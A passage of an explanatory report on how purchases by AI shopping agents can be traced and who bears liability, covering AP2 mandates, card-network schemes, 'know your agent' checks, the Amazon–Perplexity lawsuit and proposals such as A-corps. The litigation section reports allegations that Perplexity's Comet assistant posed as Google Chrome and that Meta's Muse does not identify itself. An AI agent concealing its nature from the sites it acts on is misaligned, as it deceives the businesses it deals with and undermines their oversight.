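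The manager could also wait for the final checkout and sign it herself, which AP2 calls direct mode. The service would then have her approval of this exact order.

### What each party can show afterwards

| Party | What it checks | What it may be able to produce in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing service | The goods and terms match what the manager allowed | Checkout mandate and receipt |
| Bank or wallet | The payment is within her limits | Payment mandate and receipt |
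| Card network, if involved | The payment is within her limits | Payment mandate and receipt |
| Service's payment processor | The payment credential is for this checkout | Payment mandate and receipt |
| AI agent | Nothing on the others' behalf | Both mandates and both receipts |

The fingerprint in the payment mandate doesn't reveal what the manager bought. AP2 requires a type of signature that stops people from guessing likely orders and checking whether their fingerprints match. But an investigator who obtained both the service's records and the bank's could prove that they concerned the same purchase. An ordinary bank payment provides weaker evidence, because its only link to the goods may be a note such as "invoice 4417".

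The mandates would also help if four thousand brackets arrived. If the manager had approved forty, the service should have rejected the order, and its own records would show that it didn't. If the agent had misunderstood her and drafted a mandate for four thousand, she might have signed it without reading it properly, but the seller could at least show what she had signed.

The evidence of the user's identity may be weaker. AP2 lets the service accept either a signature it can verify with the user's own credential or one from a company on a list of trusted AI agent providers. In the second case, an investigator may have to ask the provider which user approved the purchase. The mandates also don't replace the order details, so the service would still depend on the checkout for a delivery address.

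AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator would get them. The specification says it would be useful to request the checkout mandate automatically, using the transaction number from the payment mandate, but it leaves the details for later.

### Visa, Mastercard and Stripe

Visa's scheme focuses on recognising the AI agent. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa first vets each agent and gives it its own signing key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs its requests to a seller's website, and the seller checks the signature with the agent's public key.

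The agent also states whether it wants to buy a product or only get details about it, and can provide payment data. Other data helps the seller recognise a customer it already knows. Visa's *From bot to buyer* lists "who is it shopping for?" among the questions merchants need answered, and this data may be enough to answer it for a returning customer. If the camera-stand firm had never used the sourcing service, the service would probably have to rely on the name and address in the order.

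Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also requires AI agents to register. It replaces the card number with a token for the agent to use, and Mastercard means this to let banks and sellers recognise purchases made by agents. The cardholder's bank knows whose card it is, but the seller can accept the payment without the bank's identity records.

Stripe and OpenAI published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Under ACP, the AI agent sends the order directly to the seller's systems with the buyer's contact details and delivery address, and pays with a token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. The seller knows software is placing the order because the order arrives through a channel built for AI agents. The seller learns the buyer's name from the agent's company.

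*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers AP2, ACP, MPP and x402. Of these, x402 differs most from a card payment, because a seller can accept digital currency from an AI agent without asking anyone to open an account. The payment may then identify only a digital wallet, although a seller of brackets would still need a delivery address.

| How the AI agent buys | Does the seller learn that it is software? | Does the seller learn whom it acts for? |
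|---|---|---|
| AP2, without the user present | Yes, the agent signs the order | It gets proof of a user's approval, and whatever name is in the order |
| Visa | Yes, if the seller checks the signature | It can recognise a returning customer |
| Mastercard | That is the aim of the token | It gets the ordinary order details |
| Stripe and OpenAI's ACP | Yes, from the channel | It gets the contact details the agent sends |
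| The user's own login, with no scheme | Only if the agent announces itself or the seller detects it | It knows the account holder |

### "Know your agent" services

Visa's vetting is one form of "know your agent" check, a name borrowed from banks' know-your-customer checks. Trulioo and Vouched, which already sold identity checks on people, began marketing their own versions in 2025. So did Skyfire, a start-up that runs a payment network for AI agents.

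These companies verify different things. Trulioo's framework covers the company that developed the agent, whether the agent's code has changed since approval, and whether the user has given permission. Skyfire's tokens can identify the agent, the platform it runs on, and the person or business it is buying for. Vouched also offers tools for detecting AI agents that visit a website without identifying themselves as agents.

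The check on the user matters most for tracing an order. If the sourcing service learned only that a reputable company had developed the agent, it would know little about who was using it. The service could ask the developer, who might be able to identify the user but may have no records to check if the agent runs on someone's own computer. A buyer of verification services should therefore find out whether "verified" refers to the software, its developer or the customer, and which documents the vendor saw.

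The vendors also have an interest in persuading sellers that an unverified AI agent is dangerous. Identity companies sell the checks, and Visa benefits when AI agents pay by card. In Visa's launch announcement, Stephanie Cohen of Cloudflare called the two companies' work together "a vital step", but Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it gains from the same worry. The services may still be useful, but endorsements don't show how often a check catches a false identity or how many purchases go through it.

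Researchers could test vendors of "know your agent" checks by adapting the shell-company experiments. They would send each vendor some test customers with proper documents and some with poor ones, and count how many of each it approved. Incorporation firms did poorly in those experiments despite international standards, and the vendors have no comparable standard to follow.

### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

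All of these schemes depend on the AI agent taking part. Perplexity, an AI company, took a different approach with Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's servers communicate with the user's browser, often through the user's own account.

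Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had contacted the company in early August, shortly after first identifying Comet's activity in its store. Amazon accused Perplexity of trying to conceal this activity by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. It also said that it required all AI agents in its store to act transparently, and that Perplexity had refused.

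Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument in the complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

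Perplexity called the legal threat bullying. "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon," it wrote in a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). It also argued that companies have no right to discriminate against users because of the AI they have chosen to represent them. In court, it argued more narrowly that only Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

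On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The injunction ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

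On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers using the tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI agent.

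Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court reached the same result under California's anti-hacking law. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its concern that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for the customer.

But the ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. The result might also differ for an AI agent whose developer communicates directly with the shop's servers. In a footnote, the judges confirmed that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

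Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had made it harder for website owners to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The case then went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest step reported. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity is liable for breaking Amazon's terms.

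### What the dispute means for tracing

Amazon can trace a purchase made through Comet to an account holder, whether or not the assistant identifies itself, because it has the customer's login, payment details and delivery address. But it has no reliable sign that software was choosing the goods.

The August ruling fits this way of tracing because it treats the user as the person who accessed the shop. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. A customer who let an assistant do the shopping could be found to have broken the terms of service.

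Amazon has since taken a similar position on Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. It began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told customers in a pop-up that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

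Amazon evidently detected both AI agents without their help. A workshop that takes orders by email would have little chance of doing the same.

### The case for shopping unannounced

An AI agent that announces itself is easy to block, and sellers may have selfish reasons for blocking it. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Perplexity, points out that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon. A customer whose AI agent compares several shops may well buy elsewhere. The brief cites an estimate that restrictions on comparing air fares have cost travellers $7.3 billion a year.

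EFF also worries about people who depend on software to use the web. If website operators could invoke anti-hacking law against any tool they disliked, they could forbid password managers, or screen readers for people with visual impairments. To an operator, an AI agent that orders groceries for someone who can't use a mouse may look much like one that a price-comparison company runs.

Some investigations would fail if the software identified itself as software. Journalists at ProPublica used a program that posed as an ordinary customer to study how Amazon ranks products, and found that the company was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. Hosts might have discriminated less if they had known the enquiries were a test.

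These are good reasons not to treat every AI agent that doesn't identify itself as an intruder. They are weaker reasons for letting an agent stay unidentified when it pays, because EFF's brief is about anti-hacking law and relies heavily on most of Amazon's pages being open to anyone. Amazon's spokeswoman compared AI shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It is fair to expect this of a company that places orders for millions of people, but it would also let a dominant shop shut out its competitors' tools.

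A seller that knows the customer often doesn't need to be told that an AI agent placed the order. An order for forty brackets from the camera-stand firm's account can be traced to the firm whether the manager or her AI agent filled in the form. Knowing that software placed the order would be more useful if the quantity were strange, such as four thousand brackets, because the seller might then call before cutting them. For a sensitive product such as DNA from a dangerous virus, an "AI agent" label would not establish who the customer is or what the work is for.

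### The record stops at the first seller

None of the four companies' schemes passes the buyer's identity to the seller's subcontractors. AP2 defines five roles: the shopping agent, the credential provider, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the trusted surface. In the bracket order, the sourcing service is the merchant, and the workshop and the plating shop have no role. Visa's protocol likewise covers an AI agent's dealings with a merchant, and Mastercard's and Stripe's schemes also end with the sale.

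The service could use AP2 again to pay the workshop, but that would be a new purchase, with new mandates proving that the service had authorised an order for forty pieces of cut and bent metal. The workshop would have no more reason than before to learn about the camera-stand firm, and AP2 doesn't require the service to attach the manager's mandate to its own.

AP2 doesn't yet cover long delegation chains on the buyer's side either. The specification treats passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle but out of scope, so the companies involved would have to agree among themselves how to record the handovers.

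The schemes can improve the record an investigator finds after working back through each firm's invoices to the first seller. If the service had kept a copy of the signed mandate, it could then show the investigator what the manager had allowed her AI agent to buy.

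## Registration and liability rules for those who deploy AI agents

A signed mandate shows what the purchasing manager allowed her AI agent to buy, but contract and agency law determine whether her firm has to pay for the brackets. Courts had rules for buyers who order through an agent without being named long before software could place orders, and those rules still settle much of what happens once an investigator has found the principal.

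### A buyer the seller has never heard of

Suppose the camera-stand firm uses a freelance buyer, Tom, instead of an AI agent. Tom represents the firm, so agency law calls him its agent. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a set of teaching notes, sorts such purchases by what the seller knows.

| What the seller knows | Legal term for the firm | Whom the contract normally binds |
|---|---|---|
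| Tom is buying for the camera-stand firm | Disclosed principal | The firm |
| Tom is buying for someone, but not for whom | Unidentified principal | The firm and Tom |
| Only that Tom is buying | Undisclosed principal | The firm and Tom |

The parties can agree otherwise. The table assumes that Tom had authority to buy. If he had no authority and did not appear to have any, the firm has no contract with the seller unless it later approves the purchase.

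The last row may seem odd because the seller can enforce a contract against a company it didn't know existed. Rasmusen (2004) explains the rule by comparing unwanted contracts to accidents, where it makes sense to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is usually the firm, which chose Tom and can supervise him.

Secret instructions don't help the firm much either. Suppose it told Tom to spend no more than $500 and he agreed to pay $620. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which is taken from an influential summary of American case law, a hidden principal can't rely on a limit that gives the representative less authority than a seller would reasonably expect him to have. If buyers in Tom's position can normally spend $620, the firm owes $620.

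In Irish law, a seller generally cannot escape a contract just because they dislike the principal (the buyer the representative acts for), according to LegalGuide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*. But the contract doesn't bind the seller if the representative misrepresented who the principal was because the representative knew the seller would refuse.

None of these rules forces Tom to name the firm, but they give him a good reason to. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a representative who has authority and names the principal is not a party to the contract. If he doesn't name the principal and nobody pays, the seller can sue him. The seller can also sue him for any loss it suffers because he exceeded his authority.

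A representative such as Tom acts on the principal's behalf and under its control, whereas the sourcing service buys the brackets from the workshop in its own name and resells them. The camera-stand firm is therefore not the workshop's undisclosed principal, and the workshop can't normally bill the firm if the service goes bankrupt. The law on undisclosed principals helps the first seller in the chain but does little for the subcontractors.

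### The program as a tool

American law already covers purchases by software, and most of it predates today's AI agents by a quarter of a century. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The official comments treat such a program as a tool, so its acts count as those of the person using it. In one of their examples, a computer orders goods when stocks run low and puts its owner's name on the purchase order, and the order is the owner's just as if an employee had typed it.

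Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-SIGN Act also covers electronic contracts. *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that make purchases can probably bind their users in the same way. The Act's drafters foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

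The seller still has to prove whose program it was. The Act accepts any kind of evidence, and the comments mention passwords, cryptographic keys and the header a fax machine prints on a page. An agent credential would be much better evidence than a fax header, and without one the seller may struggle. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns that it can be hard to show afterwards how much authority an AI agent had, and that the shop may bear the cost of the disputed purchase in the meantime.

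Even if the order is clearly the firm's, it may have been a mistake. Forty brackets cost $620, but an order mistakenly placed for four thousand at the same unit price would cost $62,000. The Act lets a person cancel an order after mistyping a number into a seller's automated system, if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. But the comments limit this right to human errors. If the manager asked for forty and her AI agent ordered four thousand, the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract decide who pays.

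Stern and Greenwood therefore advise companies that provide AI agents to let customers review and correct a purchase before it becomes final. A customer who sees the wrong quantity and does not correct it has arguably accepted it.

Sellers are also responsible for their own software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, and the airline was liable.

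### Why the seller can't sue the software

An AI agent can't be an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency requires two persons who both agree to it, and the Act's list of persons includes individuals, companies, trusts and government agencies, but not programs. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent.

In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal authorises a representative to spend up to $100 on sending a document, and the representative spends $150. If a court finds that this exceeded his authority, he owes the extra $50. Nobody could collect that money from an AI agent, which has no property of its own. An AI agent also lacks a human representative's incentive to name the principal, because it can't become liable by keeping quiet. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they act for, as part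 of being honest, and suggest that courts may hold developers liable for harm if their agents hide it.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on the limits of comparing AI agents to legal agents, rejects the idea that an AI agent could be a "subagent", someone whom a representative appoints to help, because a subagent must be able to answer to the principal personally. In the paper's example, a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch an author's books to publishers. The author's legal relationship is with the agency, which should take full responsibility for what its software does.

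By the same reasoning, a company that offers to do a firm's purchasing with its own AI agents could be the firm's representative. An injured person or an unpaid seller would then have a second company to pursue. But the paper notes that providers often cap their liability to users in their terms of service, so a firm that has paid for four thousand brackets may recover little from the provider.

### A company for AI agents to run

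Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered company that people own and AI agents run. It could make contracts, sue and be sued, and own property that a court could seize.

The human owner would give a master signing key to an AI agent that manages the company. As with agent credentials, the manager could pass narrower permissions, or "tokens", to other AI agents. A public registry would hold the company's public keys and could also list what each key permits. A seller's computer would check a signature and its limits against the registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

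If someone later needed to trace the bracket order, the search would go like this:

1. The sourcing service produces the signature it stored with the order, which shows which token the AI agent used.
2. Each token leads to the key or token that authorised it, until the search reaches the master key.
3. The registry shows which A-corp the master key belongs to.
4. The ownership record names the human being behind the A-corp.

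If the signature was valid, the order would count as the A-corp's, and the A-corp couldn't argue that a junior program had exceeded its instructions. The investigator wouldn't have to work out whether the ordering agent was a copy of the manager or a different model, or whether it still existed.

Arbel and colleagues are less clear about who could see the owner's name. They want A-corps to disclose their owners on formation and to record any change publicly. But they also compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept while the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. They could reconcile the two by restricting access to the ownership record, but that would bring back the dispute over public registers of company owners.

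The person on the register may also have had nothing to do with the order. If the camera-stand firm formed an A-corp and had to name the people behind it, the register might list Anna, who owns 30% of the firm through a holding company and has never heard of the brackets. The firm could instead list its purchasing manager, even though she owns no part of it, but if she had no real control over the AI agents, she would be there mainly to take the blame. Researchers call this a "moral crumple zone", and Tomašev and colleagues warn against it.

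### What registration would cost, and an A-corp with no money

Arbel and colleagues describe the cost of registering and funding each A-corp as "friction" that would discourage people from creating a new one for every AI agent, but they don't give a figure for registration. Suppose registration cost $100 and each A-corp needed $1,000 of its own. A firm with a thousand AI agents could put them all in one A-corp for $1,100, or give each its own for $1.1 million. A hobbyist with one AI agent would also need $1,100 before buying anything, although the A-corp would own the $1,000 and could spend it.

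The registry itself might cost less than the checks that sellers would have to add to their ordering systems. States already register companies, websites prove their identity with similar certificates, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions by algorithm. Arbel and colleagues think the law would eventually have to compel sellers to add the checks. Otherwise some sellers would prefer not to know who was buying, and some buyers would present false credentials. Their lighter version would cover only riskier areas, such as finance and health care. It would be hard to win support for a general mandate in the United States, where the Treasury has just excused domestic companies from reporting their owners.

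The larger problem is that an A-corp may not have enough money to pay its bills. Andon Labs gave each of its fifteen AI-run businesses $1,000. If an A-corp with $1,000 ordered four thousand brackets for $62,000, the seller could collect only $1,000, because Arbel and colleagues would limit the owner's liability to the value of the A-corp by default. Without the A-corp, the camera-stand firm itself might owe the full $62,000, so a system that made the buyer easier to find could leave the seller with less money.

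Courts can already "pierce the veil" and make a company's owners pay if they underfunded it, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily with A-corps. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing, or carelessly created a harmful AI system, would be directly liable. In other cases, they defend limited liability because it would encourage people to register, and because making owners pay for something they couldn't have prevented wouldn't make them more careful. If limited liability turned out badly, they would accept unlimited liability.

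A careful seller could check how much money the A-corp had or ask for payment in advance, but someone hit by a falling camera could do neither, and winning a case to pierce the corporate veil takes time and lawyers. Compulsory insurance, or a minimum capital that rose with the A-corp's spending limit, would protect strangers better but would also raise the cost of registration.

### Accept the liability or stop

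Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" at handovers, which are set points where an AI agent must either accept all later liability or stop to get new authorization. The researchers want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. Custom metal cannot be uncut, so it makes sense to place a firebreak just before the ordering agent confirms the job.

Suppose one company provides the AI agent that collects quotes and another provides the one that places the order. At the firebreak, the first company could guarantee the rest of the purchase. If the second company's agent then ordered four thousand brackets, the camera-stand firm would claim from the first company, which could try to recover the money from the second. Alternatively, the quoting agent could stop and show the manager the drawing, the quantity and the price. If she approved the order, the record would show that she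 did so for this particular order, minutes before the workshop received it.

The guarantee gives the firm someone to claim from, so it need not trace every later handover. Fresh approval is better evidence of who wanted the brackets, which a criminal investigation would need. An A-corp's signatures would show that the order was within the limits its owner had set, even if no human had looked at it.

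A guarantee from software is worth nothing unless a person or company with money backs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task could first put money into escrow. The client would have a fixed period to challenge the result and would have to deposit a matching sum to do so. If the two sides couldn't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who got the money. An A-corp could hold such a deposit, so the two proposals could work together. But a deposit equal to the $620 price would cover only 1% of a $62,000 mistake.

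### A duty that copies itself into the next contract

An A-corp or a firebreak would cover the buyer's side of the order, but the workshop and the plating shop would still work from an email and a delivery note. Government procurement reaches subcontractors through flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to put the same duty into each subcontract.

The US Department of Defense uses a traceability rule to keep counterfeit electronics out of military equipment. The 2023 version of its clause *Sources of Electronic Parts*, DFARS 252.246-7008, requires contractors that neither made a part nor are authorised to supply it to have a process for tracking the part from its original manufacturer to the finished product that the government accepts. If a contractor can't trace a part, it becomes responsible for inspecting, testing and authenticating it. The contractor must keep the documents and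 show them to the government on request.

The contractor must also include the substance of the clause in its subcontracts for electronic parts, including the requirement to pass it on, so a subcontractor that buys from another company must do the same. The original manufacturer is exempt because there is nobody further back to trace.

The defence clause follows a part back to its maker, whereas the plating shop needs a way to reach the buyer. A similar clause for the bracket order could require each firm to:

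1. keep the order's reference number with its own record of the job for five years, as long as exporters already keep theirs;
2. give the number to any firm it hires for part of the work;
3. forward safety warnings about the order within two working days, and answer lawful requests for its records;
4. put all four duties into its contract with that firm.

The sourcing service would put the clause in its contract with the workshop, and the workshop would do the same with the plating shop. With an order number, a warning about a brittle coating can already get back to the manager if every firm chooses to copy the number, and the clause would require them to.

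Enforcement would be harder for a customer spending $620 than for the Pentagon, which can take its business elsewhere and inspect a contractor's files. The customer has little influence over a plating shop it has never heard of. If the shop lost its records, the customer could complain only to the sourcing service and would struggle to put a price on a missing number. A large sourcing service has more leverage. Xometry, which has more than four thousand active suppliers, could reach all of them by changing its standard terms, and suppliers that wanted more work would have a reason to comply.

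The clause would also add a cost to every job, though only a few jobs would ever need tracing. Putting a number on a delivery note is cheap, but a duty to identify and verify the final buyer would be excessive for most orders for brackets. Passing on a verified name would be worth the trouble for DNA from a dangerous virus.

### Three views on who should pay

Desai and Riedl think existing law and technology can cope with AI agents, provided developers keep improving how well the software follows its users' wishes. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, rather than apply it to software as if it were a person. Their best argument is that commerce between strangers already has working safeguards. A card company declines a purchase above the customer's limit and can often reverse a wrong one. They give the example of a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for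 $31.43. The customer could ask for a refund without a new theory of liability.

These safeguards work less well where no payment system checks the buyer. Riedl and Desai themselves point to bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may not know whom to ask for compensation. Someone injured by a product also has no card payment to reverse. The argument for leaving the law alone is therefore stronger for a disputed order of brackets than for an accident caused by a bracket.

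Other rules would make liability depend on what people knew. An exporter, for example, breaks the law by going ahead when it is aware of a high probability of a violation. This approach is attractive because it spares people who had no reason to suspect anything. A plating shop that coats a bracket for a weapon would be liable if its customer had told it about the weapon, but not if it had seen only forty pieces of bent metal.

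The drawback, as Arbel and colleagues point out, is that a seller who doesn't check a buyer's identity can't be blamed for what it didn't know, so many will choose not to check. Lawmakers could count whatever a company's software receives as the company's own knowledge, even if no employee reads it. They could also require everyone to ask certain questions, but a plating shop would then have to question customers about thousands of harmless jobs.

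Under strict liability, whoever deployed the AI agent would pay for the harm it caused, however careful they had been. An injured person wouldn't have to prove that a user wrote bad instructions or ignored a warning, which is hard to do because the user and the AI company hold the records. The deployer chose to use the software, profits from it and can buy insurance. Strict liability would also make a company think harder about how many AI agents to run, not only how closely to watch each one.

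Supporters would still have to decide whether the deployer is the camera-stand firm, the company that provides its AI agent, or both. The provider can correct a fault for all its customers, but only the firm knows how many brackets it needs. Arbel and colleagues object that unlimited liability for owners can't prevent harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and may seem unfair, and their objection applies here too.

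Strict liability could also make orders harder to trace. Arbel and colleagues note that people who risk liability for an AI agent would prefer that nobody could connect it to them. Strict liability increases that risk because being careful is no defence. The rule would therefore work best where sellers must verify a buyer before accepting an order, as American DNA suppliers that want federally funded customers will soon have to do. If a seller of brackets accepts any card that clears, the rule would mainly catch deployers who hadn't tried to hide.
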